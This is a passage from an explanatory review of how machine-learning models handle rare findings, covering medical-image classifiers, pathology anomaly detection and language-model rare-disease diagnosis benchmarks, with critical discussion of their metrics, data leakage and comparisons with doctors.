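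The write-down also measures the model's error only indirectly, because it compares what Zillow paid with a later forecast of what it would receive. Zillow Offers is therefore a well-documented case of losses from inaccurate forecasts, but not of a particular fault such as overfitting.

### What simulations leave out, and how quickly outcomes arrive

A simulation on past data treats prices, borrowers and sellers as fixed. It cannot show how far a fund's own purchases would have raised prices, how many competitors will adopt the same strategy or which homeowners will accept an offer. It also cannot include kinds of events that have never happened. Retrospective tests in hospitals have similar gaps, since old records cannot show how staff would have responded to an alert.

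Only results from actual use can fill these gaps, and the wait for them varies widely. A trader may learn the outcome of a forecast the next day, while a house buyer may wait months and a lender years. In medicine, the delay ranges from hours for some cases of sepsis to years for diseases that are slow to diagnose.

Even when outcomes arrive quickly, users may be slow to notice a failure. Suppose a trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 stops working, so that its true ratio falls to 0. Its measured ratio over the next year still has a 16% chance of being 1 or higher, and the difference between 0 and 1 takes about four years to reach two standard errors. By contrast, as the sepsis network in Boston aged, its PPV fell from 22% to 16%. Detecting a fall of that size with similar confidence would take about 150 alerts, and the network produced that many for every 400 patients.

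Lenders learn more from each outcome than traders do, because a default is a clearer event than a small change in price. But the outcome comes late, and lenders never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Hospitals have the same gap in their data for patients who aren't tested.

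## Rare findings in medical images and tissue samples

An image classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses still returns an answer from that list when a patient's disease is not on it. Developers tend to list a disease only if they have enough labelled images of it, so they leave out most rare diseases.

### Forced choice among known diagnoses

In many classifiers, the last step is the softmax formula. The network first computes a score s for every disease on the list, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

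p(disease c) = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_j)  (sum over all listed diseases)

Suppose a classifier can choose only eczema, acne or psoriasis, and it gives a photograph of a fourth condition scores of 4, 1 and 0, respectively. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 93.6% for eczema, 4.7% for acne and 1.7% for psoriasis. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. A photograph can therefore match all three diseases badly and still receive a confident diagnosis. An ordinary held-out test does not reveal this, because it contains only the listed diseases.

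*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier that Dolezal and colleagues built for two types of lung cancer and designed to estimate its own uncertainty. The classifier still assigned 21.5% of slides with other cancers to one of the two types with high confidence.

Chest X-ray models usually work differently, because one image can show several findings. They estimate a separate probability for each finding and can classify all of them as absent. The output for an unlisted disease may then look the same as the output for a normal image. Training labels can encourage this. In a 2026 competition with 30 listed findings, the organisers marked images that showed only unlisted abnormalities as negative for every finding.

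### Hidden subgroups within a diagnosis

A dangerous form of a disease can lack its own label even when the disease has one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

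A radiologist reviewed the errors of a copy of CheXNet and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated. The model was worse at recognising untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal.

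The second example had no obvious shortcut. A hip fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% for subtle fractures. By these percentages, about seven of the 12 missed fractures were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

Poor performance also had causes other than rarity. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, degenerative joint disease was the largest abnormal subgroup examined (43%). The model did worst on this subgroup, with an AUROC of 0.76. The original labels marked only 60% of these images as abnormal.

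Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find subgroups automatically, by grouping images that the network represented similarly. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of images in the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. In the bone and joint data, the same method hardly separated the known subgroups.

Later researchers have not solved this problem. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures do not always match the patient information that developers have, so methods that train a model to do well on its worst group lack the groups they need. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that automatic grouping can fail because training encourages a network to ignore differences in how an image was taken. The network's internal features may then no longer contain the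 difference that causes the errors.

### Common, rare and unseen findings in chest X-rays

The CXR-LT competitions measure how well models recognise findings of different frequencies. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Teams trained on 142,928 Spanish X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. The organisers then tested the models on 1,400 images with labels that radiologists had reviewed.

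The main score was average precision. To calculate it for one finding, the organisers sort the images by predicted probability, compute the PPV at the position of each true case, and average these values. A perfect ranking scores 1. If there is only one true case and it is in tenth place, the score is 0.1. The six leading teams had these average scores:

| Rank | Common findings (over 10% of images) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
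|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| 6 | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

All six teams did much better on common findings than on rare ones. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because average precision, like PPV, depends on prevalence. A random ranking would score more than 0.1 for a common finding and less than 0.01 for a rare one. The table therefore realistically shows how many false alarms accompany each true case, but it exaggerates how much worse the models are at ranking rare findings.

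The last column is close to meaningless. For hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), the winner scored 1.000, the second team 0.013 and the fourth 0.167. A single test image would produce these scores if the three models ranked it 1st, 77th and 6th. Hydropneumothorax and emphysema, another very rare finding in these data, account for about three-fifths of the winner's overall lead.

The winning model had a high average AUROC of 0.926, but its average sensitivity (the share of true cases it detected) was only 30% at the fixed decision threshold.

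A second task covered six findings for which the teams had no labelled training images: scoliosis, osteopenia, bulla, infarction, adenopathy and goitre. The leading models had learned from X-rays paired with text, so they could compare a new image with a written description of a finding. The best model had an average precision of 0.432 and a sensitivity of 10% at the fixed threshold.

Scores for individual findings varied widely around the average. The winner scored 0.878 for scoliosis, but about 71% of the test images showed scoliosis, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.71. Its results for bulla (0.640) and goitre (0.617) are more impressive, because each appeared in only about 9% of images. It scored 0.023 for infarction, which had three cases.

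"Unseen" here means that the models had no labelled examples, though the reports used in general training may well have mentioned scoliosis or goitre. Every test image showed at least one of the six findings, so the task measured how well models distinguish the findings from one another, not whether they can detect them among healthy people.

All three teams in this task scored higher on American images than on Spanish ones (0.514 compared with 0.436 for the winner), but Dong and colleagues warn against concluding that the models generalise well. The American set had only 79 images and a different mix of findings. Dong and colleagues suggest that their selection may have favoured obvious cases, but this is doubtful because the first two radiologists had disagreed on 49 of the 79.

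### Recognising that a condition is unlisted

A safer classifier would detect when none of its diagnoses fits and refer the patient to a doctor. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this with photographs from 14,427 skin cases. The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and 199 conditions with fewer than 100 cases each made up the rest.

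The simplest method flags a condition as unlisted when the highest predicted probability is low. It separated rare conditions from common ones with an AUROC of 0.721, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

Roy and colleagues then used 68 of the rare conditions, with 1,111 cases, to train the network to recognize unlisted conditions. Each of the 68 got its own class, even if it had only one or two cases. For a new patient, the network adds up the probabilities of all 68, and a high total means the condition is probably not one of the common 26. An extra term in the loss function favors separating common from rare conditions, even when the network assigns a case to the wrong rare class.

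This method had an AUROC of 0.794 on 65 rare conditions that were absent from training. The AUROC was 0.731 when the researchers used only 17 rare conditions in training, 0.774 with 34 and 0.787 with 51, so including more rare conditions helped, though by less each time. Combining five networks raised the AUROC to 0.830.

Even the combined system would refer too many patients. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unseen conditions, it also flagged 61.4% of the common ones. If 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had a rare condition, the system would flag 190 of those 200 and about 490 of the other 800. The clinic would send 68% of its patients to a doctor, most of them unnecessarily. These results may somewhat understate the system's performance, because in practice some patients would have rare conditions that were in the training data.

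### Learning what common tissue looks like

An anomaly detection model learns what normal tissue and common diseases look like and flags anything that differs, so it does not require examples of rare diseases. Dippel and colleagues applied this method to biopsies (small tissue samples) of the stomach and colon at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Ten common findings made up about 90% of cases, and the other 10% included 56 diseases.

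The researchers used 1,973 stomach and colon slides with common findings and 2,901 slides of other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver. The network learned to distinguish small patches of stomach or colon tissue from patches of the other organs. To do this well, it had to learn in detail what the common stomach and colon findings look like. A slide's anomaly score was the average score of the 10% of its patches that looked most unusual.

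The researchers kept 200 slides with uncommon findings out of training, 100 from the stomach and 100 from the colon. The AUROC for separating these from common findings was 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner, it was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon. The drop for the colon may be partly due to a harder mix of diseases. Collagenous colitis, which the method detects poorly, made up 12 of the 94 uncommon cases in Munich and four of 100 in Berlin.

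The method was weakest on subtle changes in the colon:

- Collagenous and lymphocytic colitis are inflammations that pathologists usually confirm with special stains.
- Intestinal spirochaetosis is an infection that appears only as a thin, fuzzy line of bacteria on the surface.
- Pseudomelanosis coli is a harmless brown discoloration.

Because the network examines one small patch at a time, it can also miss a disease that changes how the tissue is arranged but not how it looks close up. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), which compares 23 methods, lists blurred boundaries between normal and abnormal tissue among the difficulties of pathology images.

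The Berlin study's "uncommon" category includes diseases that are not rare in the population. Of the 100 uncommon colon slides, 23 showed ordinary colorectal cancer, 15 ulcerative colitis and eight Crohn's disease. Many of the rare diseases appeared on only one slide each. The results support the general approach, but they are weak evidence for Dippel and colleagues' expectation that it will reliably detect any cancer in these organs.

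Frederick Klauschen, one of the researchers, says in LMU's *AI in medicine* that a computer could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. At a threshold that caught all 100 uncommon stomach findings, the model cleared 36% of the common ones. For colon findings, it cleared only 4%, or 22% when the researchers excluded spirochaetosis and pseudomelanosis.

These figures do not establish that automatic diagnosis would be safe, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the same slides' scores. Even with a threshold set in advance, detecting 100 out of 100 uncommon findings would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.6%. If 10% of patients have such a finding, a 3.6% miss rate would mean nearly four missed cases per 1,000 biopsies.

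Anomaly detection suits emerging diseases better than a classifier limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, because it needs no examples of the new disease. However, it works only if the disease looks unusual, so it would miss a new virus that caused ordinary-looking inflammation. It also cannot identify the disease, so a pathologist must follow up.

### Does larger-scale training narrow the gap?

Developers hope that foundation models will also help with diseases with few examples. In the skin study, replacing a network pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on a much larger set of photographs modestly raised the AUROC for unseen conditions, from 0.770 to 0.794.

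The chest X-ray competition gives no clear evidence that pretraining on a large collection of medical images improves results on rare findings. The fourth-placed team started from a model pretrained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays and scored 0.359 on rare findings. The third-placed team used a model pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and scored 0.435. The teams' networks and training methods also differed, so this does not show that pretraining on the chest X-rays did harm.

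In the Berlin study, a network pretrained on 32,220 tissue slides detected anomalies about as well as a small network that started from random coefficients.

Pathology foundation models can also have high average scores but do poorly on difficult cases. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) compares several such models on tissue that pathologists examine during surgery. In one group of patients, the model UNI had an accuracy of 97.4% and an AUROC of 0.928. At a threshold that caught 90% of positive cases, its specificity was only 23.7%, so roughly a tenth of the positive cases received lower scores than three-quarters of the negative ones. Another model, Virchow, had almost the same accuracy (97.8%) but a specificity of 67.4% at the same sensitivity.

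Studies of "rare cancers" also use "rare" more loosely than studies of rare diseases do. The same paper classes cervical cancer as rare, with an estimated 13,360 new cases a year. Success on such cancers is weak evidence of success on a disease with a few dozen known patients. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (2025) proposes adapting foundation models with a few labelled examples of each rare subtype, but emerging diseases lack such examples.

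### Frequency and harm outside curated collections

Researchers who study rare findings have to collect them on purpose, which raises their frequency in the data. About 44% of the skin cases in the final test had rare conditions, compared with 20% in the original data, so a positive predictive value from this test would not hold in a clinic. The skin study also excluded patients with more than one skin condition, and the Munich test excluded slides with distinctive tears from the laboratory. Both occur in practice, and a model may do worse on them.

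*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) uses deliberately difficult cases, which separate novices from experts, to compare general AI models with radiologists ranging from first-year residents to senior specialists. Such a test can show how a model ranks among radiologists on hard cases but, like other stress tests, does not measure its error rate in everyday work.

Average scores also give every finding equal weight. In the chest X-ray competition, an azygos lobe, a harmless variation in the shape of the lung, counts as much as pneumoperitoneum, air in the abdomen that can mean a perforated bowel. The winner scored 0.946 on azygos lobe and 0.571 on pneumoperitoneum. The skin researchers recorded how dangerous each rare condition could become without treatment, so a test can give more weight to serious errors. The harm from a missed diagnosis also depends on whether a doctor looks at the image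 and how soon the patient returns, but image collections usually don't include this information.

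## Rare-disease diagnosis by language models

A language model can name any disease it has learned about or can look up, unlike an image classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses. In a typical test, researchers describe patients with known rare diseases, ask the model for a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each, and count how often the right one comes first (recall@1).

### The pooled result

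Nguyen and colleagues combined 19 results from 15 studies, nearly all from 2025 or later. The pooled recall@1 was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%), but individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%. The reviewers estimate that 99.6% of this variation reflects real differences between the tests rather than chance. The pooled figure is therefore of little use for predicting how a particular system would perform with a particular group of patients.

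The review's total of 39,529 cases is also larger than the number of patients. Four of the studies tested two systems on the same cases, so the total counts 10,126 cases twice. Several studies also drew on the same public collections.

Many of these collections consist of published case reports, which a language model may have read during training. Nguyen and colleagues rated the risk of such data leakage as high for 18 of the 19 results, though a high rating means only that leakage was possible. The exception was a set of 302 case reports published after 2022. Language models without added tools scored only 16–20% on these reports, lower than on most other collections. Leakage may have raised the other scores, but this set may also be harder because it contains 301 different diseases. Comparing older and newer reports of the same diseases would help separate the two explanations.

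None of the 15 studies in the review tested a system prospectively in clinical care, though some prospective work exists outside it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, for example, is partly prospective and also examines how the models' answers affect physicians.

### Whether rarity explains the gap between benchmarks

In their review, Nguyen and colleagues found a large difference in pooled recall@1 between two widely used benchmarks. It was 52.0% on RareBench, which combines cases from several public sources, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, a collection of published genetic cases in a standard format. Ultra-rare diseases make up 29.3% of the diseases in RareBench and 52.8% of those in the Phenopacket Store, according to Orphanet's prevalence data. Across the benchmarks in the review, recall@1 for models without added tools was 5.8 percentage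 points lower for every 10-point increase in the share of ultra-rare diseases.

Rarity is a plausible cause, since a model's training data contain little text about a disease with a few dozen known patients. But the reviewers made this comparison only after their planned analyses did not explain the variation, and the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

One difference between the Phenopacket Store and RareBench results is the type of system tested. The Phenopacket Store figure comes from two results, both for models without added tools. The six RareBench results appear to include two for systems with extra tools or knowledge, which scored 55.9% and 82.0%. The other four average about 44%, so the choice of systems may explain roughly a quarter of the gap between the two datasets' figures.

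Nguyen and colleagues could match only 49% of the Phenopacket Store's diseases to a prevalence figure, so the share of ultra-rare diseases in the whole collection could be anywhere from 26% to 77%. The unmatched diseases, however, are probably more obscure than average.

Benchmarks with similar shares of ultra-rare diseases can also produce different scores. The share among the case reports published after 2022 is 30.1%, almost the same as in RareBench. Yet the best models without added tools scored 32–46% on RareBench and less than 20% on the case reports. RareBench has several patients per disease on average, while the case reports have one.

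In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared their language model, RareSeek-R1, with Exomiser, which matches a patient's symptoms against a database of disease profiles and is not a language model. RareSeek-R1 scored 39.2% on RareBench and 21.0% on the Phenopacket Store, while Exomiser scored 23.2% and 27.0%. So the Phenopacket Store's cases are not harder for every method. They may be harder for language models because little has been written about ultra-rare diseases, but leakage of RareBench cases into the models' training data would produce the same pattern.

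To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to compare diseases of different prevalence within one collection, with equally detailed descriptions and the same number of patients per disease.

### Diseases inside and outside the training data

*Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (MINT; Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what happens when a disease is missing from the training data. The researchers started with an existing model that recognises genetic syndromes from face photographs and written descriptions. For each training patient, this model supplied ten likely diseases and ten unlikely ones. The researchers then trained a small text-only language model to prefer the likely diseases. The face database covers about 528 diseases.

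Training raised recall@1 on 386 held-out patients from the same database from 1.1% to 43.5%. Wang and colleagues then tested MINT on 5,980 artificial clinical notes, which other researchers had generated from structured patient records. They compared it with the original language model, without MINT's training but with access to a disease database:

| | 72 diseases in the training data (1,638 notes) | 396 diseases outside it (4,342 notes) |
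|---|---|---|
| MINT, correct diagnosis ranked first | 47.6% | 7.0% |
| Untrained model with database, ranked first | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| MINT, correct diagnosis in top ten | 66.9% | 10.5% |
| Untrained model with database, in top ten | 30.1% | 24.2% |

The unseen diseases seem to be harder to diagnose, because the untrained model also did worse on them. If MINT's recall@1 had fallen by the same proportion as the untrained model's, it would have been about 25%. It was 7.0%, so most of the drop probably comes from the missing training examples. The top-ten results are stronger evidence for this, since the same calculation gives 54% and MINT reached 10.5%.

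For diseases in its training data, MINT did slightly better on notes from a new source than on held-out patients from its own database. What it had learned about those diseases therefore generalized to new data, so it had not overfit in the strict sense.

Training taught MINT to answer from a limited list, so although it writes free text, it behaves much like an image classifier with fixed categories. Of the 396 unseen diseases, 377 never appeared in the training examples as either a likely or an unlikely answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can make a model worse at unseen diseases.

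### Full hospital records and symptom lists

RareSeek-R1 is a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it on about 149,000 texts, including 48,852 Chinese hospital records, medical reference texts, published case reports and artificial cases. Nguyen and colleagues contrast its recall@1 of 68.4% on records from the hospitals that supplied training data with 39.2% on RareBench. This looks like overfitting to those hospitals, but the other tests in the original paper suggest a different explanation:

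| Test | Patients | Diseases | Input | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that supplied training data | 4,306 | 75 | Full record | 68.4% |
| The same patients | 4,306 | 75 | Symptom list | 19.2% |
| Other hospitals | 283 | 21 | Full record | 71.9% |
| Patients with DNA sequencing at a hospital that supplied training data | 147 | 109 | Full record | 31.2% |
| RareBench | 1,197 | Over 300 | Symptom list | 39.2% |

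RareSeek did as well at other hospitals as at its own. Its lower score on RareBench is poor evidence of overfitting to an institution. RareBench contains only lists of symptoms, and when Yang and colleagues reduced their own hospitals' records to such lists, recall@1 fell to 19.2%, half the RareBench score. The RareBench score may be lower because symptom lists leave out diagnostic information such as scans, treatments and the course of the illness.

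The test at other hospitals was not very demanding, however. It covered only 21 diseases, and its patients came from a regional data platform that had also supplied some of the training records. In both hospital tests, Yang and colleagues included only patients with a well-documented diagnosis.

The 147 patients with DNA sequencing were a harder test for RareSeek, which ranked the right disease first in only 31.2% of cases. These patients came from a hospital that supplied training data, but they had 109 different diseases, whereas the larger test averaged 57 patients per disease. The two groups are not fully comparable, because doctors may have ordered sequencing for patients whose illnesses were hard to recognise. Even so, the range of diseases may affect RareSeek's accuracy more than a change of hospital does.

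Some of the full records may also contain much of the answer. Of the evidence Yang and colleagues identified in the records, excluding standard symptom terms, 8.2% came from genetic or molecular test results. RareSeek also reached a surprisingly high 47.5% from the chief complaint alone, usually a short statement of why the patient came. Some complaints may mention an earlier diagnosis, or a few easily recognised diseases may account for many of the patients. In either case, 68.4% would overstate how well RareSeek does when nobody has yet named the illness.

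Results from an American hospital are much lower. In MIMIC-RD, a test with 145 patients from the Boston database MIMIC-IV, the general model Llama 3.3 ranked the correct diagnosis first for 28 patients (a recall@1 of 19.3%). Nguyen and colleagues list the model's input as standard symptom terms rather than full notes, so the low score may again partly reflect missing information. They also rated the study's method of defining the correct diagnoses as having a high risk of bias. If some of those reference diagnoses were wrong, the score may understate the model's accuracy.

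### Language models and Exomiser

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy of traditional tools. They compared seven language models with Exomiser, a traditional tool, on 5,213 Phenopacket Store cases covering 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser received each patient's symptoms as standard terms, an average of 16 per patient, and the language models received the same information in a short text. Neither Exomiser nor the language models received genetic data.

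| | Correct diagnosis first | In top three | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

The comparison is large. Several of the researchers help to develop Exomiser, but they scored all answers automatically by the same rules, which limits the room for favouritism. Exomiser may still have an advantage, because curators compile its disease profiles from the medical literature, possibly including some of the reports that supplied the test cases. That would be data leakage in Exomiser's favour.

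The language models are also old. OpenAI released this version of o1-preview in September 2024. A newer general language model, GPT-5, has overtaken Exomiser on at least one collection of symptom lists. Yang and colleagues tested it on RareBench, where it ranked the right diagnosis first in 35.3% of cases, compared with 23.2% for Exomiser. Exomiser still placed the right diagnosis in the top ten about as often as RareSeek (57.5% compared with 57.7%).

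Whether Exomiser or a language model does better depends heavily on the input. On the 4,306 hospital records, Exomiser scored 5.7% using symptoms that Yang and colleagues had extracted with software, while OpenAI's o1 scored 48.7% using the full records. Exomiser improved considerably when it received only symptoms known to belong to the patient's disease, which suggests that irrelevant symptoms had lowered its score. But clinicians can't select symptoms this way before they know the diagnosis. A clinic where experts record symptoms carefully may do well with Exomiser, while one that has only ordinary notes would probably do better with a language model.

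Scores also depend on what counts as a correct diagnosis. On the same 5,213 cases, Exomiser's recall@1 was 35.5% for Reese and colleagues but 27.0% for Yang and colleagues. Reese and colleagues accepted the general name of a disease when the patient had one of its genetic subtypes, while Yang and colleagues required an exact match. The software versions may also have differed. Such differences make it risky to compare scores across papers.

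Exomiser's usual task also differs from this test, because laboratories normally give it DNA data as well. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 4,877 patients with a confirmed genetic diagnosis, in which Exomiser ranked the responsible gene first in 82.6% of cases.

### Retrieval and tools

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A disease that appears in only a few training documents may change the weights too little for the model to recall it. A reference database, by contrast, has an entry for an ultra-rare disease just as it does for a more common one.

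With retrieval, software turns the patient's description into a search query and finds the closest matches among such entries, for example in Orphanet or in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases. It then adds them to the model's instructions. The model compares them with the patient and writes its ranked list, so it does not need to have learned every disease in training. This explains how a language model without MINT's specialised training could beat MINT on unseen diseases.

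Nguyen and colleagues found a pooled recall@1 of 52.5% for systems with retrieval, multi-step reasoning or specialised training, compared with 35.4% for language models alone. The two groups were evaluated on different tests, so this is only rough evidence that the additions help. In the four studies that tested both kinds of system on the same cases, the additions improved recall@1 by 4.5 to 36 percentage points.

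Yang and colleagues measured what retrieval contributes for different kinds of input. They built a database that links diseases to their symptoms, genes and genetic variants, and tested RareSeek with and without it:

| Patients and input | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 147 hospital patients, full record | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| 147 hospital patients, variants only | 47.7% | 55.7% |
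| 147 hospital patients, record and variants | 57.5% | 77.0% |
| Phenopacket Store, symptom list | 21.0% | 41.4% |
| Phenopacket Store, variants only | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Phenopacket Store, symptom list and variants | 55.0% | 73.4% |

Retrieval nearly doubled recall@1 for symptom lists but made almost no difference for full hospital records, where the improvement was about three patients. Differences in vocabulary probably explain this. The Phenopacket Store and the database describe symptoms in the same standard terms, so matching entries are easy to find. Doctors' notes describe the same symptoms in other words, among many unrelated details.

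Retrieval also depends heavily on the input. MINT's comparison model ranked the right disease first for 26.5% and 13.8% of the notes derived from structured records, but for only 0.9% of the 386 patients from the face database, whose descriptions often list just a few symptoms.

RareSeek's results with genetic variants need particular caution because, in both tests, much of the diagnostic work was done before the model started. A sequencing report can list hundreds of candidate variants, and finding the one that causes the disease is a large part of diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 9,588 Phenopacket Store files and found an average of 1.1 variants per patient, already identified as the cause. The hospital patients' variants had also passed through a selection step.

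RareSeek's database may also contain some of the test answers. It includes 635,439 variants from two catalogues of known disease-causing variants, and the Phenopacket Store's cases come from published reports. If a catalogue lists a test patient's variant together with the disease, RareSeek can simply look up the diagnosis. This would help future patients with a known variant, but it does not show how RareSeek would perform on a new one. Similarly, a system that searches the medical literature may find the report a test case came from, unless researchers block access to it.

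*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) describes DeepRare, which combines language models with more than 40 specialised tools and current sources of knowledge. On seven public datasets with 5,426 cases, its average recall@1 was about 57%, compared with about 26% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 on its own. This large improvement comes from the whole system, including the extra reasoning steps, so it does not measure the value of retrieval alone.

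DeepRare's scores also varied widely between datasets. Nguyen and colleagues report that it scored 73% on RAMEDIS, a set of 74 diseases of which about 5% are ultra-rare, but 29% on a set of 355 diseases from MIMIC-IV. It scored 70% and 56% on two other collections whose diseases have the same median prevalence, 0.5 per million. Tools therefore raise accuracy, but a model's accuracy on one group of patients still doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

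Retrieval has a clear advantage for newly described diseases because developers can add a new entry to a database without retraining the model. Researchers identify about 260 to 280 new rare diseases every year, according to *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025), an earlier paper on DeepRare. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that existing databases do not fully cover newly described diseases, and an emerging condition has no entry at first.

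### Comparisons with doctors

In the best-known result in favour of these systems, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for five rare-disease specialists, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepRare Outperforms Doctors at Diagnosing Rare Diseases, Nature Study Shows* (2026). The comparison with doctors used only 163 cases, although some accounts apply the 64% to all nine of DeepRare's datasets. The difference is about 16 patients, and each percentage has a margin of error of seven or eight points. DeepRare was probably at least as good as the specialists on these cases, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

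The specialists also had less information than they would in practice, where they can examine the patient, ask questions and order tests. Their task was to identify diseases from complex lists of symptoms, according to RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026). The comparison shows that DeepRare is good at matching symptoms to diseases, which is one difficult part of diagnosis. Its developers present it as an assistant for doctors rather than a replacement.

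Yang and colleagues tested whether a language model, RareSeek, helps doctors. Nine doctors, three at each of three levels of seniority, diagnosed 110 patients from full records without consulting reference works. Two weeks later, they diagnosed the same patients again, this time with access to RareSeek's answers and reasoning.

| | Recall@1 alone | Recall@1 with RareSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 37.6% | 54.5% |
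| Mid-level doctors | 47.9% | 59.7% |
| Senior doctors | 57.6% | 67.0% |

RareSeek with retrieval scored 58.2% on its own. Senior doctors using RareSeek scored higher than either did alone, so they must have accepted many of its correct answers and rejected some of its wrong ones. Junior doctors improved the most, but they would have scored slightly higher by copying RareSeek's first answer every time.

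No group of doctors repeated the task without RareSeek, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the cases a second time. The doctors, unlike RareSeek, could not consult a database, and they might also have improved with access to ordinary reference works. All 110 patients had one of 12 diseases, so the experiment provides little evidence about the thousands of other rare diseases.

### Unsolved cases

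Benchmark tests use cases that have already been correctly diagnosed, but it is more useful to patients to know whether a language model can help when doctors have failed. *AI Models Could Improve Diagnosis and Care for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave genomic data from 376 unsolved cases to OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a reasoning model that can search the web. The model generated the most plausible genetic explanation for each patient, with supporting reasoning. Experts reviewed these explanations, and doctors ordered further tests where they seemed justified. This led to confirmed diagnoses in 18 cases (4.8%).

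The 18 diagnoses are stronger evidence that the model is useful in practice than a high benchmark score would be. The model could not have memorised them, because nobody had made them before. Doctors confirmed them by further testing.

The 4.8% is not comparable with a recall@1 of 43%. Earlier investigations had already solved the easier cases, and some of the remaining patients may have diseases that nobody has described or illnesses with no single genetic cause. The model's diagnosis may also be correct in some cases that doctors have not yet been able to confirm.

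It is hard to tell how much a language model contributes to new diagnoses in old cases, because researchers link more genes to diseases every year and experts who reopen those cases can find new diagnoses without a model. A fair test would randomly assign unsolved cases to experts working with or without the model and give both groups the same amount of time. It would also count false leads, which take up experts' time and may expose patients to unnecessary tests.

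### Noticing a rare disease among ordinary patients

In all the tests so far, doctors already knew or suspected that the patients had a rare disease, and the model is often told this in its instructions. MINT, for example, requires exactly ten potential rare diseases, so "probably a common illness" is not an acceptable answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RareSeek has no specific way to rule out common diseases. A system with a high recall@1 could therefore suggest a rare disease for every patient with a headache, and these benchmarks would not reveal it.

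In ordinary practice, someone first has to notice that a patient might have a rare disease. Rare diseases together affect about 3.5–6% of people. Screening for any rare disease therefore produces far fewer false alarms per true case than screening equally accurately for a single disease that affects 1 in 2,000. At a combined prevalence of 5%, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 49%, but nobody has shown that a language model reaches this sensitivity and specificity among ordinary patients.

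Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tried to find such patients in the records of a large American children's hospital. Language models sorted diagnosis codes and read clinical notes, and boosted decision trees used each child's earlier diagnoses to estimate how closely the child resembled patients who had received genetic testing. The system screened 175,842 children who had no record of a diagnostic genetic test or a confirmed genetic diagnosis.

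On held-out patients, the two versions of the decision trees had AUROCs of 0.794 and 0.808. These figures measure how well the system predicts who received a genetic test, not who had a rare disease. Children whose doctors never suspected a genetic illness would usually not have been tested, and they are the most important ones to find through screening. Liu and colleagues used a training method that treats untested children as unknown rather than healthy, but this does not fix the same problem in the evaluation.

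They therefore made several further checks, including one of what happened after the screening date. Of the patients whom both the decision trees and an older set of rules had flagged, 26.5% later had some kind of genetic evaluation, compared with 3.6% of a low-scoring group. The system evidently identified many patients whom doctors later suspected of having a genetic condition.

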